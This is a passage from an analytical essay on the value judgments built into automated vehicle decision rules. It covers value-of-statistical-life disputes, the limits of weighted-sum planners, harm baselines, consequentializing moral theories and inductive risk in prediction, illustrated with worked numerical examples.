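Long before 2026, critics of money values for life objected that rich people can pay more for safety than poor people, so a measure based on payment gives rich people's lives more value. If the ε of 1 in the department's formula applied between people as well as over time, someone with half the average income would have a VSL of $7.1 million. A car that used individual values would then give a cyclist half the weight of a passenger who earned twice as much.

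Agencies avoid this by using one average value for everyone within a country. Some economists reply that a single value can hurt the poor if they have to pay for safety measures when they would rather have the money. This objection is fair for a rule that makes every car more expensive, but much weaker when somebody else pays, as when a factory has to clean up the air over a poor district. It doesn't apply to a cyclist who pays nothing for the car's software.

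Others object to putting any price on life. The standard reply is that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small changes in risk, and that anyone who limits spending on safety implicitly makes the same trade-off. That answers the charge that economists put a price on people, but it leaves the problem of consent. The workers in the wage studies accepted a risk in return for extra pay, whereas people who breathe dirty air or cycle past an automated car have usually not been offered any compensation for the risk.

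An EPA spokeswoman defended the 2026 change by saying that "dollars and cents don't define" the worth of the health benefits, which is close to what opponents of pricing have always said. But a procedure that adds up dollars gives no weight to anything without a price. Refusing to price lives therefore protects people only if the procedure protects them in some other way, such as through the health-based limits in the Clean Air Act.

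The dispute over age peaked in 2003, after EPA published alternative estimates for an air pollution plan that valued preventing the death of someone over 70 at 37 percent less than preventing a younger person's death. The adjustment relied on an old British survey. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and after protests from older people, EPA head Christine Todd Whitman promised in May 2003 that the agency would not use it in its decisions.

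Dudley still thinks age should matter, because society would pay more to let an 8-year-old live to 81 than to let an 80-year-old do so. At $700,000 per year of life, the middle of Viscusi's range, and a 3 percent discount rate, the child's 73 extra years would be worth about $20.6 million and the older person's single year $0.7 million. With the same VSL for all ages, each is worth $14.2 million. This matters in practice for air pollution because many of the deaths EPA predicted were of elderly people with few years left.

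The opposing view is that an older person has the same claim to protection as anyone else, however long they are likely to live. Choosing either method means taking a side, because counting life-years favours the young, while a flat VSL gives the older person's one remaining year the same value as the child's 73. For cars, a flat value is at least compatible with the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions based on age.

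### From a population to a crash

The VSL may be a poor guide to a choice between two people in a crash, even if it is useful for air pollution or road building. One reason is that the figure of $14.2 million is based on people's attitudes to small risks, which don't reveal their attitudes to large ones. The Department of Transportation assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, but warns that this fails for large risks. Someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would, by the same proportion, pay $1.42 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk, which few people could afford. Most people would not accept any amount of money to face certain death.

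In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction between the death of a particular person and a statistical death, where nobody can tell in advance who will die. When a government declines to build a crash barrier because it would cost too much, every driver faces a slightly higher risk and pays slightly less tax, which each of them could accept as a reasonable bargain. If a car steers into a cyclist to spare its passenger, the cyclist bears the whole loss and the passenger gets the whole benefit. The cyclist can object that no bargain took place, and an average of what other people would pay for safety doesn't answer that objection.

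A defender can reply that engineers write the car's rules years earlier, for millions of journeys, when nobody knows who will be the passenger and who the cyclist, so the car isn't choosing between identified people. This works well for ordinary driving, where the planner compares tiny risks and most people are sometimes in cars and sometimes on foot. The argument is weaker for people who cycle every day and will never own an automated car, because they can predict that they will be the cyclist.

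Even for someone who accepts this reply, the VSL is little help in deciding whom to protect. It assigns everyone the same $14.2 million, so it gives no reason to favour the passenger over the cyclist or the reverse. Designers can use it to work out how much delay a small gain in safety is worth, and they can use the injury fractions to work out how many broken legs are as bad as a death. A regulator that wants the cyclist to count for more, because the passenger chose to bring a heavy machine onto the road, will have to get that weight from another source.

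## Moral views that weights alone cannot express

Engineers write the rule that applies whatever weights a regulator chooses. One way to test the claim that this rule is neutral is to look for a reasonable choice that it never makes under any weights.

### A manoeuvre that no weights select

Suppose the car in the earlier example has a third option, manoeuvre C, which gives the passenger and the cyclist the same risk.

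| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total, cyclist's weight 1 | Total, cyclist's weight 1.75 | Total, cyclist's weight 2 | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.0135 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Manoeuvre B | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.0135 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Manoeuvre C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.01375 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

With the passenger's weight at 1 and the cyclist's at w, C has a lower total than A only if 0.005 + 0.005w < 0.010 + 0.002w, which means w must be below 1.67. C has a lower total than B only if w is above 2, so no value of w makes the car choose C. Setting the passenger's weight to zero doesn't either, because the car then takes A, the safest option for the cyclist.

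Yet C isn't an obvious mistake. Neither A nor B is safer than C for both people, and a rule that minimises the highest individual risk selects C. Someone could want C because they think nobody should face a large risk just to make another person a little safer. The engineers ruled out C when they chose the weighted sum, whatever weights the supplier provides.

C is only slightly too risky for a weighted sum to select. On a graph of the two risks, the straight line between A and B passes through the point where the passenger's risk is 0.005 and the cyclist's is about 0.00486. C lies just above this line because its risk to the cyclist is 0.005, and a weighted sum never selects an option above the line. If C's risk to the cyclist were 0.0048, C would be below the line, and any weight between about 1.67 and 1.79 would select it.

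The same problem arises in ordinary robotics. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023), Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora planned paths for a robot around two obstacles, trading path length against distance from the obstacles. They looked for Pareto-optimal paths, meaning that no other path is better on one objective without being worse on another. A weighted sum of the two objectives found only a small share of these paths, and no weights produced the intermediate trade-offs. In a similar example in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), an external decision maker sets the weights, but no choice of weights makes the robot go between the obstacles.

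A defender of the weighted sum can reasonably reply that choosing randomly between A and B could be better than C. If the car took A two times in seven and B the other five, the passenger's average risk would be 0.005 and the cyclist's about 0.00486. The cyclist would be slightly safer than under C, and the passenger no worse off. For a fleet that meets the same situation thousands of times, always taking C seems to expose cyclists to needless risk. But the weighted sum doesn't produce this mixture, because at any weight except 1.75 it selects the same option every time. The engineers would have to add the lottery to the decision procedure.

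Wilde and colleagues recommend replacing the sum with a weighted maximum, which scores each option by its largest weighted objective. This rule needs no more weights than the sum, and for each Pareto-optimal option, some setting of the weights selects it. In the example, the car takes B if the cyclist's weight is below 0.83, C if it is between 0.83 and 2, and A if it is above 2.

The weighted maximum is not neutral either, because a supplier sets one weight for all situations. Suppose a legislature wants to minimise total risk. In the example, the car should then take B, which requires a cyclist's weight below 0.83. In another situation, the first option might carry risks of 0.006 to the passenger and 0.003 to the cyclist, and the second a risk of 0.005 to each. The first option has the lower total, but the weighted maximum selects it only if the cyclist's weight is above 1.2. No single weight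 works in both situations, so the weighted maximum cannot express the legislature's policy, which the weighted sum was built to express.

Engineers may also choose between these rules for computational rather than moral reasons. Many planners search a network of possible path segments, and a weighted sum makes that search fast. Wilde and colleagues prove that the same search with a weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

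### What counts as harm, and compared with what

A rule that minimises harm needs a baseline, because an outcome is harmful only compared with something better. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm, roughly, as how far an outcome falls below a "default" level of wellbeing. It gives the example of a patient who can take medication, which keeps them stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, or have surgery, which could restore them to 1 or kill them. Suppose the risk of death is 10 percent.

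| | Expected harm, default 1 | Expected harm, default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.5 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Surgery does less harm if the default is full health, but medication does less harm if the patient has been on it for years and regards their present state as normal. Only one person is at risk, so that person's weight multiplies every entry and can't affect the choice.

A default can even have the same effect as a moral prohibition. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. Adding up wellbeing favours killing Billy. But if the default is everyone's current state of health, leaving Billy alone harms nobody, so a hospital that minimises harm will not kill him.

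Researchers disagree about which baseline to use for measuring harm. Suppose half the people with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares each treatment with doing nothing. By that standard, treatment 1 harms nobody, and treatment 2 harms the 10 percent of patients who die from it but would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and find that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 percent.

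Beckers and colleagues object that if doing nothing is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so does better than one who uses treatment 2. This objection applies to a rule that only minimises harm, whereas Richens and colleagues subtract harm, multiplied by an aversion factor λ, from the expected benefit. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues reply that comparing a treatment with the best possible action in every case may suit a doctor who can tell in advance how each patient will respond, but it isn't how people normally measure a medicine's harms.

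For a car, the choice of baseline could make the weights irrelevant. Suppose manoeuvre B keeps the car in its lane, and engineers count only the risk that a manoeuvre adds compared with staying in the lane. B then adds no risk to anyone, while A adds 0.007 to the passenger's risk and C adds 0.002, so the car takes B at any positive weights. If A is the manoeuvre that keeps the car in its lane, the car always takes A.

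### Why a weight needs a range

Planners often convert different considerations to a common scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst value that the engineers expect. A weight then applies to the whole range, so changing the range changes what the weight means.

Suppose a regulator gives risk a weight of 0.8 and delay a weight of 0.2. An injury risk of 0.010 and a delay of 60 seconds each score 1. The car can drive slowly, with a risk of 0.002 and a delay of 30 seconds, or quickly, with a risk of 0.004 and no delay. The engineers then extend the risk range to 0.020 so that the software can also handle more dangerous roads.

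| | Total, risk range up to 0.010 | Total, risk range up to 0.020 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Drive quickly | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

The car now drives quickly, although the regulator's weights and the risks on this road haven't changed. With the old range, it accepted at most 0.00125 of extra risk to save 30 seconds. With the new one, it accepts up to 0.0025. To keep the original trade-off, the regulator would have to raise the ratio of the two weights from 4 to 8. A survey question such as "How important is safety compared with speed?" can't supply these ratios, because it doesn't specify a range.

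The spacing within a range matters too. If engineers used the levels of the Abbreviated Injury Scale directly as scores, a death (level 6) would count as much as six minor injuries (level 1). With the US Department of Transportation's fractions, a death would count as much as 333 minor injuries.

### Harms that don't simply add up

In a weighted sum, each harm makes an outcome worse by the same amount, whatever else happens. But breaking both of someone's arms is arguably more than twice as bad as breaking one, because a person with one good arm can still eat and dress. Engineers can add a separate weight for the combination, but ten kinds of harm have 45 possible pairs, and each pair that interacts needs its own weight.

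Philosophers have long disputed the assumption that the goodness of a whole equals the sum of the goodness of its parts, which Brown (2011) calls "atomism" in *Consequentialize This*. G. E. Moore warned against it in 1903. Two things may each be good on their own but bad in combination.

The distribution of harm raises a similar problem. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people effectively at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would judge the policies differently. Raising the weight on the minority's harm would penalise the second policy, but it would also give the group priority even when it bears no more than its share of the harm.

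Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty, α, whenever a group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than an amount β. If the minority has exactly 1,000 members, its average harm is 1 under the second policy, compared with 0.01 for the population, so a β of 0.5 would trigger the penalty. However, someone has to list the protected groups in advance, and a new motorway could concentrate its harm on a neighbourhood that nobody had listed.

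Adding up harms also means that enough small harms outweigh any large one. If a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, 1,000,001 headaches are worse than a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross observes that most people would deny this for any number of headaches. Yet people accept small risks of death for small benefits, such as driving to a pharmacy for headache tablets, so they can't consistently treat every chance of death as worse than any number of headaches. Adding up harms avoids this inconsistency, and some people will regard that as a reason to trust the sum over their first reaction, but trusting it is still a moral position.

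### How cautious to be

Expected harm treats a certain small injury and a small chance of a terrible one as equally bad if their averages are equal. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also care about how the possible outcomes are spread around the average. For a harm of size h that occurs with probability p, Buchak's approach gives

risk-weighted harm = [1 − r(1 − p)]·h

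where the function r describes an attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected harm, while r(x) = x² describes a cautious person. In the table, a death has size 1 and a minor injury has size 0.1, and both would happen to the same passenger.

| | Expected harm | Risk-weighted harm, r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Certain minor injury | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 percent risk of death | 0.060 | 0.116 |
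| 50 percent risk of minor injury | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 3 percent risk of death | 0.030 | 0.059 |

The cautious person chooses the certain injury from the first two options and the risk of death from the last two. No weight on the passenger can reproduce this pattern, because the weight cancels out within each pair. Engineers could make the car avoid the 6 percent risk of death by scoring a death at 2 instead of 1, but it would then avoid the 3 percent risk too, since halving both probabilities halves both expected harms. Defenders of expected utility reply that the cautious pattern is irrational. If they are right, excluding it loses nothing, but using the procedure still means adopting their position in the dispute.

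Beckers and colleagues also transform probabilities, but to match how people react. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves that risk. They score a quick arrival at 1, a slower one at 0.9 and a fatal crash at −1,000,000. The expected score is then about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, yet in the example most people want a car that drives at the limit. A rule that treats such tiny probabilities as zero also favors driving at the limit.

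A builder should ask whether this habit is wise before copying it. Across a billion such journeys, the higher speed would cause about 500 more deaths. People also overestimate some small risks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more died as a result.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, treat an AI agent's attitude to risk as a separate matter for its designers to settle. They ask two questions that a list of harm weights doesn't answer: whether an agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk, and what limits designers should place on that attitude, since an agent that copies a reckless user may endanger other people.

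### Priority rules and rights

Some people believe that a car should never endanger a cyclist to save time, however much time is at stake. Giving injuries a very large weight does not express this rule. If a second of delay counts as 1 and a serious injury as 1,000,000, the car will still take up to a one in a million risk of injury for each second saved. Raising the injury weight tenfold only lowers that limit to one in ten million. According to *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), no method of combining objectives into one score can reproduce a strict priority order when the options vary continuously, as a car's speed and position do.

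A large enough weight on safety may approximate a strict priority well enough, since few people would object to a risk of one in a trillion. The bigger problem is that driving always creates some risk, so a strict priority for safety would keep the car parked. Designers therefore usually apply the priority only above a threshold, as in the TUM planner and the goal function based on the Dutch survey. Setting that threshold is a moral decision separate from choosing the weights.

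Rights raise a different problem, because they restrict what an agent may do and not just what may happen. Suppose a car could swerve into a cyclist and, by doing so, block a lorry that would otherwise kill two pedestrians. A weighted sum with equal weights favours swerving. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", which forbid violating a right even to prevent more violations by others. Giving the cyclist a weight of 3 would stop the car from swerving. But it would also make the car protect one cyclist over two pedestrians when it had to brake towards one or the other, which the side constraint doesn't require.

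### A planner with a list of blanks

Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, try to accommodate several of these views in one planning model. They keep the model's five steps fixed and list the "value-laden terms" that experts, lawmakers and the public still need to specify.

| Step | What the planner does | What others must specify |
|---|---|---|
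| 1 | Estimates each road user's risk on every trajectory | How to measure collision probability and harm |
| 2 | Checks whether it can fulfil its safety duties and, if it can't, stops considering comfort and speed | The duties, and the risk level that breaches them |
| 3 | Excludes trajectories that combine a high collision probability with severe harm | The thresholds for probability and harm |
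| 4 | Multiplies each person's risk by a vulnerability factor | The types of road user and their factors |
| 5 | Adds weighted inequality to weighted total risk and picks the lowest result | The principles for distributing risk, and their weights |

Someone who supplies weights and looks only at those weights would miss a lot, including the choice of how to measure what is being weighted. For harm alone, Poszler and colleagues give possible measures that include the change in velocity, the risk of death and several injury scales.

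The model can select manoeuvre C because step 5 includes inequality. Poszler and colleagues use example factors of 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles, and weight inequality and total risk at 0.5 each. A then scores 0.0050, B 0.0048 and C 0.0040. Adding this principle to the procedure makes it possible to choose C, which no weights on the two people could do.

The fixed order of the steps also has moral effects. The planner measures inequality after applying the vulnerability factors, so two risks count as equal when the passenger's is 1.6 times the cyclist's. A legislature might raise the weight on inequality expecting the car to equalise the actual risks, but the car would instead move them toward that 1.6 ratio. This may be fair, since the passenger's vehicle creates most of the danger, but legislators couldn't tell from the name "inequality" that the weight works this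 way.

Step 3 can also override the goal of reducing expected harm. Under the example thresholds, a trajectory with a collision probability above 0.6 must not cause harm above 0.8, and one with a probability above 0.8 must not cause harm above 0.7. The planner would exclude a trajectory with a collision probability of 0.61 and a harm of 0.81, which has an expected harm of about 0.49, but keep one with a certain collision and a harm of 0.7, which has an expected harm of 0.7. Poszler and colleagues stress that their numbers are only illustrations and that real risk limits would have to be far lower, but any pair of thresholds with this structure can exclude an option with less expected harm than one it keeps.

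Poszler and colleagues' worked example doesn't test the final weights. The car can hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. Step 3 excludes hitting the pedestrian. Of the remaining options, hitting the oncoming vehicle has both the lowest total risk and the lowest inequality, so the model chooses it whatever weights the supplier sets. They have yet to test the whole model in simulation.

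### Rewriting moral theories as rankings

A defender of neutrality can reply that all these views are about which outcomes are better, so a procedure that picks the best outcome can serve any of them. Philosophers call this strategy "consequentializing", after consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. James Dreier's 1993 method is to count whatever a theory treats as relevant to an action as part of the outcome. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, it gets a "lexically prior" negative weight, one that takes priority over everything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this can be done for any plausible theory.

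The recipe can handle side constraints if each agent has its own ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander should prefer one broken promise to two, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank breaking his own as worse. A car could likewise rank "this car steered into someone who was not in danger" as worse than two deaths that the car did not cause.

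Brown nevertheless proves that the strategy has limits. A theory fits a single ranking of outcomes only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** which outcomes are right to choose must not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every situation must contain at least one permissible option.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another is wrong in some situation, the second must stay wrong wherever the first is available.

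Theories with side constraints violate the agent neutrality condition. Brown argues that giving each person their own ranking amounts to having many things to maximise, not one. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, however, argues that even an agent-neutral theory can include such constraints by assessing outcomes from a first-person point of view. The dispute matters little for a car, because its builder only needs a ranking for that car.

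Absolute prohibitions can create dilemmas. If a theory forbids a car from ever putting a person at risk, and every manoeuvre puts someone at risk, then every manoeuvre is wrong under that theory. Ranking the manoeuvres still produces a choice, which is useful because the car has to do something, but the ranking doesn't show that none of the options was acceptable.

The dominance condition excludes some more ordinary policies. Suppose a regulator accepts any manoeuvre whose total risk is within 25 percent of the lowest available. With equal weights, the totals are 0.012 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.010 for C, so B and C are acceptable and A isn't. If a parked van makes B impossible, the lowest total becomes 0.010 and A becomes acceptable too. No fixed ranking of A and C can produce both results. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses a similar case, in which a polite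 guest never takes the largest slice of cake, so whether a medium slice is polite depends on the other slices. One could add context to an option's description, as in "a medium slice when a larger one is available", but if every option includes its whole context, no option appears in two situations and the ranking explains nothing.

Even theories that pass Brown's tests may not fit a list of weights. "Minimise the highest individual risk" gives a complete and consistent ranking of the three manoeuvres, with C first, B second and A third. The rule doesn't depend on who is choosing, it always permits at least one option, and it satisfies dominance. Yet no weights on the two people's risks can put C first. The reply that any theory can be turned into a ranking therefore doesn't show that a weighted sum can express it, because a weighted sum can express only rankings that come from adding up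 a fixed set of features. Engineers can add features such as broken promises, unequal risks or swerving, but doing so changes the procedure.

Some moral theories need two rankings. Schefflerian utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, uses one ranking of what is better for other people and another that counts the agent's own interests ten times. It permits an act unless some alternative is better on both. The theory is meant to let people favour themselves within limits, or sacrifice themselves if they wish. If the passenger stands in for the agent, A is the best manoeuvre for others, and B is the best when the passenger's risk counts tenfold. No alternative beats C on both rankings, so all three are permissible. A single list of weights can't express this, and the car would need a further rule to choose among the three.

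A committed opponent of consequentialism may also reject the whole exercise of translating moral rules into weights. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder describes how an absolute ban on lying becomes an instruction to give one's own lies infinite disvalue. Both versions forbid the same acts, but for different reasons. Dietrich and List think an accurate account of a theory should include its reasons, and they propose a format that specifies which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. This format covers many more theories than a list of weights does, but filling it in would mean writing most of a moral theory, which would leave the builder little of the choice rule to keep fixed.

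### Leaving the choice of rule to outsiders

A more modest defence is that builders can offer several rules and let outsiders choose. Evans and colleagues' moral profiles already work this way. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) do something similar in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, for systems that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. They put six questions to the people who run the system and those it affects. These include how to measure benefit and harm, which groups to compare, and whether justice means equality, doing the most for the worst-off group, or some other pattern.

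This is an improvement, because a regulator who wanted C could have it if the menu included both the weighted sum and the rule that minimises the highest risk. But someone has to decide what the menu includes. Hertweck and colleagues' framework assumes that people can express the relevant values as amounts of benefit or harm, that decisions are yes or no, and that analysts compare two groups. A person who thinks some grounds for refusing a loan are wrong, however the benefits are distributed, may not find that view on the menu.

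Outsiders could also write the menu, but they would need a procedure for deciding what goes on it, and choosing that procedure would raise the same question. If the outsiders disagreed, a majority vote and a minority veto might produce different menus. Each time the builder delegates one choice, another remains, so the builder can never reach a morally neutral procedure.

The menu still has a purpose despite the regress. A legislature works under procedural rules that it did not create from scratch, yet people can criticise and amend them. Similarly, a builder can publish the menu, explain the omissions and let others propose additions. The builder can then no longer claim neutrality, but people can inspect and dispute the procedure.

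Offering more decision rules has a practical drawback, however, because the same weight can mean different things under different rules. With a cyclist's weight of 1.9, the weighted sum selects A and the weighted maximum selects C. The difference is greater in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), where a weight is a minimum standard and not a multiplier. If privacy has a weight of 2, a result that scores 1 on privacy fails, however well it scores on everything else. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their system suits one family of moral views, in which several values matter and an outcome only has to be good enough.

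Survey weights are especially hard to move between rules. The weights from the Dutch survey and the Moral Machine voting system come from models that add up features, so a regulator that switched to another rule couldn't simply reuse them. Researchers would have to fit a new model to the existing answers, and perhaps ask people new questions.

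## Value judgments in estimating the risks

Predictions, like the choice rule, may depend on moral judgments, even though a cyclist's chance of injury seems to be a matter of fact whoever sets the weights. Prediction software works from limited evidence, and some of its mistakes are worse than others. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim when someone must judge how bad each error would be. Since the 1950s they have disputed whether scientists can avoid making such judgments.

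### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the classic argument in 1953:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with complete certainty.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
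5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

Suppose a factory tests samples from a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate bearings, and finds that the two batches are equally likely to be sound. The factory could reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because a bad vaccine would do far more damage.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) discussed this example and rejected the first premise. The claim that a vaccine contains no live polio virus doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. The evidence might be strong enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the claim will mislead either the doctor or the vet. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should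 report how probable the claim is and let each user decide what to do about it, which would completely separate facts from values.

### When a probability is high enough

Once the user has a probability, the costs of the two possible errors determine when to act on it. Let p be the probability of harm, F the cost of a false alarm (taking precautions when no harm was coming) and M the cost of a miss (taking none when it was). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·F, and the expected cost of not acting is p·M. Acting is better when p·M > (1 − p)·F, which rearranges to

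p > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, or 50 percent. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. A car that detects a shape with a 20 percent chance of being a pedestrian should drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

The same rule shows why the doctor and the vet can use the same probability and still make different decisions. Suppose a batch of vaccine has a 2 percent chance of containing live virus. If giving children a contaminated batch is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a sound one, the doctor's threshold is about 0.1 percent, so the doctor should throw the batch away. If the ratio for monkeys is 10 to 1, the vet's threshold is about 9 percent, so the vet should use the batch.

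The TUM planner mostly follows Jeffrey's advice, since it puts estimated risks into the weighted sum without first deciding whether a collision "will" happen. But before any planner can predict a cyclist's path, the car's detection software has to decide whether there is a cyclist. If the software discards every object that is less than 50 percent likely to be real, a cyclist rated at 20 percent never reaches the planner, and the weighted sum omits the risk to that cyclist. A 50 percent cut-off treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, even if the engineer chose it only because it was the default.

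This also limits the separability claim. Suppose the engineers chose their cut-off for a ratio of 10 to 1, and a regulator then doubles the cyclist's weight. A miss now counts as twice as bad, so the cut-off should fall from 1/11 to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If nobody tells the detection team, the regulator's change will only partly affect how the car drives. Engineers could avoid this by passing every possible object to the planner along with its probability, but the planner would then have to process many more objects at each time step.

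### Whether the probabilities are free of values

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply that scientists only assign probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 percent, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that the objection was weighty and that difficulties like it might be fatal to his view.

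Heather Douglas has done the most to revive Rudner's argument. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Scientists have to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model in which small doses are safe and one in which every dose adds risk. If they wrongly find dioxins dangerous, regulators may shut down useful businesses, and if they wrongly find them safe, people will be exposed to a poison. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas concludes that scientists have a moral responsibility to consider these consequences. Reporting a probability doesn't remove the responsibility, because the probability may be wrong too. She writes that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment" (quoted in Betz 2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*).

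Uncertainty about a probability need not change what a car that minimises expected harm does. If the software assigns equal probability to a cyclist's risk being 0.002 or 0.010, the expected harm is the same as if the risk were known to be 0.006, so the car makes the same choice. But engineers still have to decide when they have tested the estimates enough. Another million miles of testing would make the estimates more reliable but delay the car's release. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the remaining errors could be.

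*Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (Parker, 2014) sets out a different argument, which Eric Winsberg developed partly with Justin Biddle. Climate scientists estimate probabilities from the spread of results across many computer models. Those results depend on decades of choices about which physical processes to include and how to represent them. The evidence often didn't settle these choices, and Winsberg thinks social values did, for example by leading scientists to prioritize predicting droughts over predicting air pressure high in the atmosphere. Nobody can now work out how each choice affected the final probabilities and correct for it.

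Parker thinks this exaggerates the influence of values. Scientists may have added one process before another only because they already had the computer code or understood that process best. Rough estimates are also less sensitive to such choices than exact ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes an outcome as "likely" if its probability is at least 66 percent, and a small change in the models will seldom move an outcome into another category. Parker adds that Douglas's objection still applies to rough estimates, since they can also be wrong. Majszak (2025) also argues that climate scientists don't handle every kind of uncertainty by appealing to values, but finds that the tacit knowledge and intuition they use instead are just as subjective.

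A choice made for an innocent reason can still have unequal effects. If a developer records far more cars than bicycles because cars are more common, its software will probably predict cyclists less accurately, and cyclists will bear the consequences. Parker reads Jeffrey as allowing values to influence what scientists investigate, but not how they judge the evidence they have. By that standard, the developer's estimates could still be value-free if the software reported greater uncertainty in its predictions about cyclists.

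### Reporting uncertainty and acting on it

Betz defends value-free science by extending Jeffrey's reply. Rudner's argument works only if scientists have to commit to claims that might well be wrong, and Betz thinks they can always say something weaker. They can give a range, say that an outcome is consistent with what they know, or state what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. They can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia. Betz models this approach on the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

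Critics reply that scientists still have to fit their views into the form that policymakers need. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this is one reason science advisers can't avoid value judgments in practice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, likewise argues that the IPCC has to "translate" claims. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, so a scientist whose confidence is around 90 percent must choose between "likely" and "very likely". The weaker term could lead a government to prepare too little, and the stronger could lead it to spend too much.

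A car can't give a minister a carefully hedged statement and wait for a decision. Suppose that in the example of the two manoeuvres, the software can only estimate that the cyclist's risk under B is between 0.003 and 0.012. With equal weights, A's total is still 0.012, while B's is between 0.006 and 0.015. A car programmed to use the middle of the range scores B at 0.0105 and takes it. A car programmed to use the top of the range takes A. Betz would leave the choice between these rules to democratically legitimate decision makers, but if a regulator never makes it, the engineers will have to. EPA also adopted a rule for handling uncertainty when it left uncertain health benefits out of its totals.

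Always assuming the worst is not a safe default either. Jeffrey called this policy "an unprofitable extreme of caution." He thought assuming the worst was sometimes appropriate, but noted that nobody had explained when.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty about the probabilities, and where neither scientists nor decision makers are likely to manipulate or misunderstand those probabilities. Climate science doesn't meet these conditions. Cars come closer, because developers can compare predictions with what happened on millions of journeys, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. But serious crashes, which matter most, are rare, so predictions about them are the hardest to check.

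### How Philadelphia chose a cost ratio

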